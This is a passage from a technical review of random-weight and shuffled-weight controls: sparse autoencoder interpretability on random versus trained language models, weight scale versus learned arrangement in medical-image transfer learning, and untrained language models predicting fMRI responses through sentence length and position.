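| Noise control | 0 | No visible pattern | 0.503 | 0.556 |

The combination of high entropy and a high score distinguishes the trained network, as in its feature for celebrities' names. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, since the noise control has it too. In the random networks, features that fired on more tokens tended to have worse explanations. This link was weaker in the trained network, where some features fired on a wide range of tokens that one explanation still covered.

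The average interpretability score hides this because simpler features tend to score higher. "Fires on the word 'record'" is about the easiest rule to write down and check. A trained network can therefore score lower than a random one because it learned more complicated features in its later layers. Bad explanations also account for some of the loss. All five examples published for the layer 28 feature in the table mention Procter & Gamble, but Llama described the feature as short fragments of words. A wrong explanation can also score well. For a feature in the embeddings-kept redraw that fires on the ending of "undaunted" and "haunted", Llama named the wrong token, "ol", but the explanation still scored 0.926, perhaps because it mentioned that the token was often a suffix.

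Entropy is also an imperfect measure of abstraction, and Heap and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. A feature that fires only on "bank", and only in passages about rivers, has an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context, which a trained network may have learned to use. A feature that fires on "record", "Record" and "records" has a higher entropy but is no more abstract. Comparing how features respond to the same word in different contexts would address the first case.

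### Studies in which training made a clear difference

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already tried a random control in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights and inspected the features by hand. Many features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't find a convincing interpretation for them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

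These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found single-token features in random networks, and both found more complicated, interpretable ones only after training. Bricken and colleagues compared the kinds of features, whereas the trained and random Pythia models tied on average scores, in which a feature for the token "file" counts as much as one for a whole topic.

Heap and colleagues cite a stronger contrast from chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that autoencoders did far better on a trained chess model than on a random one. Researchers can check features against known facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. The move Nf3 puts one there, but whether it is still there twenty moves later depends on the moves played since. A feature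 that fires on a single token can't track that, so preserving token identity isn't enough to do well.

To support a claim that an autoencoder has found learned computation, researchers therefore need a test that token detectors fail. Similarly, they needed tests that depend on word order to support claims about sentence encoders.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They first tested whether autoencoders find known features. They built artificial activations, each with 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none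 of the true directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

With real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues used three partly random autoencoders as baselines:

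- The frozen decoder keeps the random directions dⱼ it starts with. Only the encoder and the constants learn.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights, so each feature responds to a random combination of activations. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

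They trained these autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with fully trained ones. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini write explanations of features and use them to predict which passages would activate each feature. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and fits a probe to it alone. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

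In the paper's headline figures, partly random autoencoders score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores, as the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen one. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

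| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
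| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the frozen encoder on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, on one-feature probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20, so "match" is too strong a word. With only three runs each, the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence of a tie. The frozen encoder also falls well short on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

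The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline. An edit that changes nothing fails to move Paris to Japan but leaves every other fact intact, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen autoencoder on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing. Measured from 0.5, the first frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's gain. On Llama, even fully trained autoencoders reached only 0.53, so the test can barely distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones on that model.

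The soft-frozen decoder does equal the fully trained one on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so almost any feature direction f is nearly perpendicular to r. Training can set u close to f, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with f, against about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given true feature is practically zero. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for substantial learning.

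The paper's own test with tighter limits suggests that this learning matters for editing. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. Uniformly random directions that could not move scored 0.562. One-feature probing showed no such trend (0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669, in the same order), so learned directions seem to matter hardly at all for that test. This may be because the dictionary is so large. With 73,728 features, some will line up with a concept by luck, and the test uses only the best one.

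### Which part to randomize

The frozen baselines test whether the autoencoder's learned directions or learned encoder were needed to get the score. They can't show what Gemma learned, because Gemma is trained in every row of the table. A random dictionary that separates positive from negative reviews uses activations that Gemma's training produced, much as a random projection preserves what was in the word vectors.

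| | Trained language model | Random language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained autoencoder | The usual analysis | Heap and colleagues |
| Partly random autoencoder | Korznikov and colleagues | In neither paper |

The first row compares language models, and the first column compares methods. A tie in one comparison doesn't imply a tie in the other. Suppose the full analysis scores 0.90, the score with a random language model is 0.60, and the score with a frozen decoder is 0.88. Training the language model then clearly mattered, but the score gives little reason to believe that the autoencoder's particular directions are the ones the model uses. Filling the empty cell would show what score the input and the pipeline produce when both the language model and the directions are untrained.

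A claim about a particular feature, such as "this direction is the model's concept of kindness", needs both controls and a check that the feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something the model encodes, but the researcher can't assume that the model itself divides its activations that way.

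## Learned features or weight scale in transfer to medical images

In most of the cases so far, researchers kept the random network frozen and analysed its activations. Training a network from random weights can also serve as a control for claims about what earlier training contributed.

Medical image collections are often small because experts have to label the images. Researchers therefore usually start with a network already trained, or pretrained, on ImageNet, a set of about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They then replace the last layer with a new one for the diagnoses and continue training on the medical images, which is called fine-tuning. The usual explanation for why pretraining helps is that the network reuses features it learned from photographs, such as detectors for edges and textures.

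Evidence for feature reuse often comes from comparing a pretrained network with the same architecture trained from a fresh initialization. In *IViT* (2026), for example, a network for recognizing skin diseases reached about 84% accuracy after five training steps from ImageNet weights, against about 57% from random ones. The paper attributes the difference to low-level features learned in pretraining. But a fresh initialization discards the scale of the pretrained weights as well as their arrangement, and scale alone can change how fast a network learns.

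### How weight scale affects training

Each training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient of the loss L, which measures the network's error. Take a layer followed by batch normalization and multiply its weights W by c. Normalization cancels the change, so L(cW) = L(W). Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

c ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)

The gradient is c times smaller at the larger weights, so each step changes them by a proportion c² times smaller. Doubling the weights therefore has the same initial effect as dividing the layer's learning rate by four. With Adam, a common optimizer that largely cancels the size of the gradient, doubling them is like halving the learning rate. So weight size still matters in training, even where batch normalization makes it irrelevant to a frozen network. A pretrained network could learn faster simply because the size of its weights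 suits the chosen learning rate.

In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) isolated an effect of weight scale. They trained a small image network to memorize random labels, then measured how quickly it could memorize a new set. Keeping only the last layer's weights and resetting the rest preserved a substantial head start. That layer's norm had grown almost 24-fold during pretraining, and when they scaled it back to its initial value, the head start disappeared. They call weight scale "an important confounder in transfer learning experiments". Medical transfer normally discards the last layer, so this effect can't explain its benefits, but the transferred layers also keep their pretrained scale.

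### Small gains on two large datasets

Raghu and colleagues used about 250,000 retinal training photographs, labelled for diabetic eye disease, and 223,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, labelled for five conditions. They trained ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and four smaller convolutional networks from both pretrained and random weights, with three runs of each.

On the retinal images, pretraining raised the AUROC from 96.4% to 96.7% for ResNet-50 and from 96.6% to 96.7% for Inception-v3. None of the smaller networks gained more than 0.1 points. On the X-rays, ResNet-50 averaged 83.5% over the five conditions when trained from random weights and 83.2% from pretrained ones. The effect varied somewhat between conditions and networks, and pretraining improved all four smaller networks on edema (fluid in the lungs), two of them by almost five points.

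The pretrained features were useful, even though they improved final accuracy only slightly. Raghu and colleagues also froze the lower layers and trained only the later ones. Pretrained layers then did much better than random ones on the retinal images, although the gap was smaller on the X-rays. With hundreds of thousands of images, a network that can adjust all its weights apparently learns what the task requires from either initialization.

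### The moment-matched start

Even where final accuracy was similar, the pretrained networks learned faster. To find out how much of this came from scale, Raghu and colleagues trained networks from their moment-matched redraw, "Mean Var", which keeps the scale but not the features. ResNet-50 learned much faster from Mean Var than from a fresh initialization on the retinal images, and faster on four of the five X-ray conditions. The effect was weaker in smaller networks. If we compare pretrained weights only with a fresh initialization, we therefore credit the features with some speed that comes from scale.

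An appendix adds two random starts that also keep the extreme values. One draws each weight from the full set of pretrained values, and the other shuffles those values. ResNet-50 learned at about the same speed from all three starts. The shape of the weight distribution therefore seems to add little once the mean and variance match, and the pretrained network's remaining speed advantage probably comes from how its weights are arranged. The learned batch normalization settings could also explain it, but copying them into the redraw gave the worst result of the three options Raghu and colleagues tried.

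Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from the lowest layers. Copying only the first pretrained layer into a random ResNet-50 gave the largest single increase in training speed. But filling that layer with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns generated from a formula, worked equally well once the researchers matched the scale of their weights to that of the learned filters. The first layer therefore helps by detecting simple patterns such as edges, which doesn't require training on photographs.

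With less data, the redraw also helped final accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50 on the retinal images.

| Training images | Fresh initialization | Mean Var | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the redraw recovers 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining adds. The differences in the other rows are small and may be noise, since the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these scores.

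### Splitting the gain on five datasets

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) used the same three kinds of start on more varied data. Their five datasets ranged in size from 3,662 retinal photographs (APTOS2019) to 327,680 images of lymph node tissue (PatchCamelyon). The other three were CheXpert, a set of mammograms and a set of skin lesion photographs (ISIC 2019). They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and two vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-T, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They ran each combination five times.

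Their "statistics transfer" is a moment-matched redraw, so the gain from pretraining splits into two parts:

pretrained − fresh = (statistics − fresh) + (pretrained − statistics)

The first part estimates how much scale contributes, and the second estimates how much the arrangement contributes. In the table, APTOS2019 scores are quadratic kappas, which measure agreement with the correct disease grade and penalize larger errors more. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The other scores are AUROCs.

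| Network and dataset | Fresh | Statistics | Pretrained | Scale | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, APTOS2019 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | +0.037 | +0.173 |
| InceptionV3, APTOS2019 | 0.835 | 0.796 | 0.873 | −0.039 | +0.077 |
| ResNet50, APTOS2019 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | +0.003 | +0.040 |
| DeiT-S, CheXpert | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | −0.006 | +0.058 |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | −0.002 | +0.006 |
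| ResNet50, PatchCamelyon | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | +0.011 | +0.001 |

For DeiT-S on APTOS2019, scale accounts for about 18% of the 0.210 gain and the arrangement for 82%. For ResNet50 on CheXpert, the same calculation would give −50% and 150%, because the total gain is only 0.004 and the two parts have opposite signs. In such cases, reporting the parts in the score's units is better.

InceptionV3 on APTOS2019 has an apparent gain of 0.038 over a fresh initialization but 0.077 over the redraw. The redraw scored lower than the fresh initialization, so it was the less strict control here, even though it keeps more of the pretrained network. The 0.038 is the practical benefit of using pretrained weights instead of training from scratch. The 0.077 is the benefit of the pretrained weights' arrangement when their scale is held fixed, and part of it only makes up for a scale that works badly without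 that arrangement.

Across 20 combinations of network and dataset, the redraw beat the fresh initialization in ten, lost in nine and tied in one. The pretrained weights beat the redraw in all 20, and their arrangement contributed more than their scale in 19. The exception was ResNet50 on PatchCamelyon, where scale accounted for almost all of the gain.

Matsoukas and colleagues say that weight statistics largely explain the small gains convolutional networks get from pretraining on the two biggest datasets. Their scores support this only for ResNet50 on PatchCamelyon. On CheXpert, both convolutional networks scored slightly lower with weights redrawn from the pretrained statistics than with a fresh initialization. On PatchCamelyon, InceptionV3 scored the same with either.

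The estimates of scale also depend on the learning rate, which was 0.0003 for the fresh initialization and 0.0001 for the other two starts. Changing the learning rate can have the same effect as changing the weight scale, so the first part of the split combines both effects. The second part compares starts that share a learning rate, but it would be an overestimate if 0.0001 suited the pretrained weights better than the redraw.

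The arrangement of the pretrained weights seems to have helped DeiT-S learn local attention. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels by design, but this transformer has to learn to attend to nearby patches. When fine-tuned on medical images from the redraw, it attended mostly across the whole image in every layer, whereas with pretrained early layers it used a mixture of local and global attention. Transferring just the early layers also produced most of its gain in accuracy. In convolutional networks on the smaller datasets, the gain grew more evenly with the number of layers transferred.

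### Reconciling the two studies

Matsoukas and colleagues describe the earlier result as an isolated case that their own findings don't contradict. Both studies found that standard convolutional networks gained little final accuracy from transfer on CheXpert, a large dataset of images very unlike ImageNet photographs. The gains were much larger for smaller datasets and vision transformers. Raghu and colleagues' main evidence for scale is also about the speed of learning, while the split above is about the final score. A redraw can speed up training without changing the final score.

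The first study therefore does not show that pretraining rarely matters in medicine. If a team with a few thousand retinal photographs and DeiT-S assumed so, it might train from scratch and get a kappa of 0.684, compared with 0.894 from pretrained weights. If it assumed instead that scale provides most of the benefit, it might use the redraw and get 0.721.

Papers still cite the earlier result without its conditions. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) notes that dental datasets are modest in size and cites Raghu and colleagues as finding that transfer often gains little over lightweight models trained directly on the target data. This is fair for small networks, which gained at most 0.3 points from transfer in a test with 5,000 retinal images, but ResNet-50 gained 2.4 points in the same test.

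Dataset size and architecture don't explain every difference between the studies. Weight scale accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points that ResNet-50 gained with 10,000 retinal images in Raghu and colleagues' study, but only 0.003 of the 0.043 that it gained with 3,662 images in Matsoukas and colleagues' study. The metrics and images differ, but the learning rate may also be responsible. Raghu and colleagues used standard settings without tuning them for each model, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues gave the fresh initialization a higher learning rate, which could have provided the same advantage as better-scaled weights. Tuning the learning rate separately for each of the three initializations, on the same data, would test this.

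### Shuffling weights from early in training

Transfer experiments usually copy weights from the end of pretraining. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, asked whether weights from early in training are valuable because of their distribution. They studied ResNet-20, a small photo classifier, after 500 steps, just over one of its 160 passes through the data.

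They used heavily pruned networks, in which poor starting weights do more visible damage. To make one, they trained the full network, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero and returned the rest to their values from step 500. They repeated this several times. With 16.8% of the weights left, the pruned network could still train to the full network's accuracy. Networks whose weights were returned to their values from step 0 did worse.

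When the researchers shuffled the weights from step 500 or step 2,000, either within each layer or across the whole network, final accuracy fell to about the level reached from the step-0 weights. The distribution of weight values alone therefore didn't preserve the benefit of early training. Shuffling within each filter lowered accuracy slightly less, but it also changed the weights less. Across all their perturbations, larger changes to the weights generally went with lower accuracy, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference between types of shuffle.

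This result concerns the final accuracy of pruned networks, so it doesn't contradict the faster learning that Raghu and colleagues got from shuffled weights. Shuffling is also a harsher test for pruned networks, because pruning chooses which connections to keep based on their trained values, and shuffling breaks the match between those connections and their weights.

### Arrangement without reusable image features

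The arrangement part of the split includes everything that a redraw destroys, not only feature reuse, although it is often taken as a measure of reuse. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) changed the images instead of the weights. They cut the fine-tuning images into blocks and shuffled them, down to single pixels, so that edge and shape detectors became useless. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, which supports feature reuse. But the pretrained networks still learned at a fairly steady speed, while those with fresh weights slowed sharply.

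They attributed the remaining benefit to low-level image statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values. These differ from the weight statistics that a moment-matched redraw preserves. The comparison included only pretrained and freshly initialized weights, so it can't separate the effect of learned image statistics from that of weight scale.

Yu and Guth pretrained a network on images of random pixels, which contain no shapes to learn. The pretraining still helped the network memorize random labels for photographs, and the convolutional layers carried part of the benefit even after the researchers reset their norms. This is weak evidence against weight scale as the explanation, because those norms had grown by only 19%. But a further test showed that the arrangement of the weights mattered.

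For each convolutional weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, the researchers replaced U with its initial value and kept the trained Σ and V. This changes the directions of the layer's outputs but preserves WᵀW, which determines how strongly the layer amplifies each input direction. Some of the head start survived after they realigned the layers to fit together, but none survived when they kept only the trained U. The useful arrangement therefore lay partly in which inputs the layers amplified, and it arose without any image content. So an advantage over a moment-matched redraw doesn't by itself prove that a network is reusing edge or texture detectors.

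### Newer tests in image generation and language

In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) extended the comparison to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained transformers on about 530,000 CT and MRI images and measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. In models that work directly on pixels, starting from ImageNet weights lowered this distance by 22% to 34%. Redrawing the weights at random with matched moments did not recover the gain. The training set had more than twice as many images as CheXpert, so a large dataset alone doesn't make pretrained weights unimportant.

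Georgiou and colleagues also examined what the pretrained weights provided. The quality of the generated images correlated, at 0.85 in absolute value, with a measure of whether nearby patches had more similar activations than distant ones. How well a linear probe could read image categories from the activations didn't predict quality. This suggests that pretraining helps by organizing the representation spatially, but a correlation can't establish that as the cause.

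Researchers have used the same controls on small language models pretrained on text generated by simple rules, such as nested brackets. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer before fine-tuning. They expressed the result as the share of the benefit that survived:

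(shuffled − fresh) / (pretrained − fresh)

Performance on retrieving an item from a long sequence and on adding numbers was highly sensitive to shuffling. Sorting and language modelling kept more of their benefit, so the contribution of scale depends on the task as well as the network. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also shuffled weights within layers and concluded that the benefit depends on the weights' precise structure. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) tested both a moment-matched redraw and shuffled weights on a task that requires following a chain of links. Both did significantly worse than the intact weights.

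Spiridonov and colleagues copied one trained property at a time into frozen random image networks. No single property explained the gap in input recoverability between the trained and random versions of every network, even though the trained versions had all learned from the same photographs. Matching how often units were active was enough for AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0 needed the trained batch normalization settings, and MobileNetV2 needed the trained singular vectors.

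## Predicting brain responses to sound and language

Neuroscientists often claim that trained networks predict brain activity because training gave them brain-like representations. The evidence usually comes from an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's activations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers present the same sounds or sentences to people and to the network. For each voxel, they fit a weighted sum of a layer's activations to the responses to some of these stimuli, usually with ridge regression because the layer has more units than there are stimuli. They check how well this sum predicts the voxel's responses to the remaining stimuli. An encoding model is a probe whose labels are brain responses. A good score means that some combination of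 units varies with the voxel's response across these stimuli, which can happen because of any stimulus property that affects both.

### Nineteen audio networks and their permuted copies

Tuckute and colleagues tested 19 trained audio networks. Nine came from other groups and did tasks such as transcribing speech or captioning recordings. The researchers trained the other ten themselves, using two convolutional architectures. Each of these ten learned to recognize words, speakers, sound events or musical genres, or the first three together.

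The brain data came from two earlier fMRI experiments, with 8 and 20 listeners, that used the same 165 two-second natural sounds. The researchers fitted each regression on 83 sounds and tested it on the other 82, repeating this for ten random splits. For each voxel, they chose the network stage (a layer or block of layers) that predicted best, mostly using different splits from those used for the score.

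They also corrected for measurement noise, so that a perfect model would score 100% even with a noisy scanner. They divided the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses by the product of their reliabilities. If the correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected share of variance explained is 0.36/0.72, or 50%.

Most of the trained networks explained between 60% and 75% of this explainable variance. Tuckute and colleagues compared the networks with a standard model of the auditory cortex, a set of hand-designed filters that measure how sound energy varies over time and frequency. All ten of their own networks and five of the nine others predicted better than the filters. They then permuted the parameters within each stage of every network. Each permuted network predicted worse than its trained original, and none predicted better than the filters.

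The learned arrangement of the parameters therefore improved prediction in all 19 networks. But four of the trained networks did worse than the standard acoustic model, whose filters are untrained. That model is harder to beat than a random control, and only the 15 networks that beat both support the stronger claim that training captured something the standard model lacks.

### Which responses depend on training

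An earlier analysis described the voxels' responses as mixtures of six components. The best trained network explained 61% to 88% of the variance in each component. Permuting its parameters greatly reduced the scores for the components selective for pitch, speech and music, but had much less effect on the two that reflect sound frequency. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that frequency is easy to read from a convolutional network whatever its weights, because the network's input comes from a simulated cochlea, which already separates sound by frequency. The input and architecture are therefore enough to predict some brain responses, while others depend on training.

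Several of the networks trained for the study heard identical sounds and differed only in the labels they learned. Training on sound events gave the best predictions of the pitch and music components, and the speech tasks generally gave the best predictions of the speech component. Exposure to the sounds alone can't explain these differences.

The primary auditory cortex, which processes sound first, also matched earlier stages of the trained networks than each of the three surrounding regions did, in both datasets (p < 0.005 in all six tests). In the permuted networks, none of the six differences was significant (all p > 0.16). This counts against the idea that the architecture alone produces the pattern, which was plausible because deeper stages combine information over longer stretches of sound even with random weights. It is weaker evidence than the drop in prediction, because when every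 stage predicts a voxel poorly, noise can easily determine which stage comes out best, and that could hide a real pattern.

### What permuting the parameters leaves open

Permuting the trained weights preserves their size and distribution, so it rules these out as the source of the trained networks' advantage, which a fresh initialization does not. It also doesn't require knowing the starting distributions, which were unknown for some of the networks from other groups.

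As with other shuffled controls, the spectrum and the activation scale can still differ. Overall scale probably didn't matter for the regression, because the researchers chose the ridge penalty from values between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁴⁹. Differences in scale between units could have mattered, because they didn't standardize the units. But they did standardize each unit in a representational similarity analysis, which compares how alike pairs of sounds are in the network and in the brain. In that analysis, the permuted networks again scored no higher than the hand-designed filters.

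Standardizing the recorded activations can't restore distinctions between sounds that earlier layers have lost. Tuckute and colleagues measured each stage's effective dimensionality,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions. If the variance is spread equally over three directions, the result is 3. The brain responses had values of 8.75 and 5.32 in the two datasets, and a stage with a much lower value can't account for all of their variance. Trained networks tended to have higher values than permuted ones, so some of the permuted networks' deficit may come from treating different sounds as nearly the same. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because dimensionality accounted for only about 20% of the variation in prediction between stages. A control that redraws the singular vectors and keeps the trained spectrum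 would be a more direct test of whether uneven amplification matters.

### Untrained language models with high scores

With language, random networks did much better. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer transformer trained to predict the next token, had the best scores and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Untrained transformers also predicted brain responses surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the transformer architecture itself may make a model's computations more brain-like.

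According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues built on this idea. They attributed the untrained models' success to the way the models split text into tokens and to their attention layers, and proposed that the brain's language system might resemble an untrained encoder that supplies features to a trained decoder.

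Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for a simpler explanation in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They concentrated on the Pereira dataset, in which people read short passages one sentence at a time. Its first experiment has 384 sentences and nine participants, and its second has 243 sentences and six participants. The researchers described each sentence only by its number of words and its position in the passage (first to fourth), then compared predictions from these two properties with predictions from the best layer of each of ten randomly initialized copies of GPT2-XL.

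Length and position alone predicted the responses better than the untrained network did, and adding the network to them didn't improve the average. It significantly improved prediction in fewer than 2% of voxels before correction for multiple tests, and in none afterwards. To measure the overlap, the researchers calculated what share of a network's explained variance the simple features also explain:

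share = 1 − [R²(simple features + network) − R²(simple features)] / R²(network)

The share is 0% if adding the network to the simple features raises R² by as much as the network achieves alone, and 100% if adding it brings no gain. For the trained GPT2-XL in the first experiment, the average R² is 0.0340 for the network and simple features combined, 0.0147 for the simple features alone and 0.0315 for the network alone, which gives a share of about 39%. The table shows the published shares, which are averages over participants. Each of the last three rows adds a feature to the row above.

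| Network | Simple features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT2-XL | Length and position | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Trained GPT2-XL | Length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Trained GPT2-XL | Adding fixed word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Trained GPT2-XL | Adding word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Trained GPT2-XL | Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The test can detect a substantial contribution from a network, since it found one from the trained network, whose layers are as wide as the untrained network's. But each layer provides 1,600 numbers per sentence, so a regression on a few hundred sentences can easily overfit and hide a real gain. The test could therefore have missed a small contribution from the untrained network.

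### How random weights carry length and position

The network's activations encode sentence length because of a nonlinear function inside each layer. GPT2-XL uses GELU, which turns an input z into zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If z is standard normal, its mean is 0, but the mean of the output is 1/(2√π), about 0.28. The next weight matrix turns these positive averages into a fixed vector m, which the layer adds to every token. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations over the tokens in each sentence, so the sum for a sentence of n tokens includes n × m, and a linear regression can read n from it.

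GPT2-XL adds to each input token a vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. In the untrained network, these vectors are random but fixed. The researchers fed in each sentence together with the earlier ones from its passage. The third sentence might occupy places 30 to 44 in one passage and 28 to 45 in another, so the sums of their token vectors share most of their position vectors. The regression therefore gets similar inputs for third sentences, whatever their words.

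Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to all three datasets, using position and word rate (the number of words per brain measurement). In each dataset, these features accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. The result is least informative for the Blank dataset, in which people listened to stories, because even the trained network explained almost no variance there, and a percentage of a near-zero quantity is unstable.

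In the Fedorenko dataset, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded activity while people read eight-word sentences one word at a time. Sentence length was constant, so word position was the only simple feature. Position may track language processing, because activity at many electrodes increases over the sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. The untrained network might therefore predict a response that reflects language processing. But a model that only counted words would predict it about as well, so the network's score is not evidence that transformers process language as the brain does.

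### Shuffled test sentences

The way Schrimpf and colleagues divided their data also inflated the scores. They assigned individual sentences at random to the fitting and test sets, so the test set could include the third sentence of a passage while the fitting set included the second and fourth. Brain responses close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can score well by predicting a response similar to those for neighbouring sentences.

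To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It gives each sentence its own indicator and blurs that indicator into neighbouring sentences from the same passage, but never into other passages. With shuffled sentences, this model beat the trained GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. By design, it could predict nothing when whole passages were kept together in either the fitting or the test set. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled sentences, but its middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out.

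These figures are for the trained network. An untrained transformer probably benefits from shuffling too, because its attention layers tend to average over the preceding text. Sentences from the same passage then share much of the same average, so they resemble one another as the blurred indicators do. Shuffling can't explain the untrained network's whole score, however, because the network still predicted brain responses when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. They traced this remaining score to length and position.

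The audio study also used random splits, but its stimuli were separate two-second sounds rather than consecutive parts of a text, so the same problem is less likely there.

### What remains of the architectural reading

In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, which predates both reanalyses, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed argument for taking untrained language models seriously. They pointed out that "untrained" can mean several things. When they drew all of a model's weights from a normal distribution, its ability to predict fMRI responses fell to about zero. They suggested that developers may build useful biases into the standard starting weights, much as evolution shapes the brain before any learning.

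This shows that the architecture alone isn't enough, since the same architecture can score well or not at all depending on how researchers draw its weights. But the better starting weights may only transmit length and position more clearly, without being brain-like. The GELU calculation gives one way this could happen. If the function's inputs are ten times smaller, its mean output is about 70 times smaller, and the length signal becomes much weaker relative to everything else. According to Hadidi and colleagues, this study also used shuffled splits, so its scores for untrained models need rechecking.

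Another objection is that the critics' datasets are unusual. Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*), reviewing the 2025 preprint by Hadidi and colleagues, agreed that shuffled splits had undermined central results but warned against applying the conclusion to the whole field. The datasets are small, and two use short, artificial texts. The analysis also covers only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Nastase suggested that simple features might predict responses in these areas unusually well.

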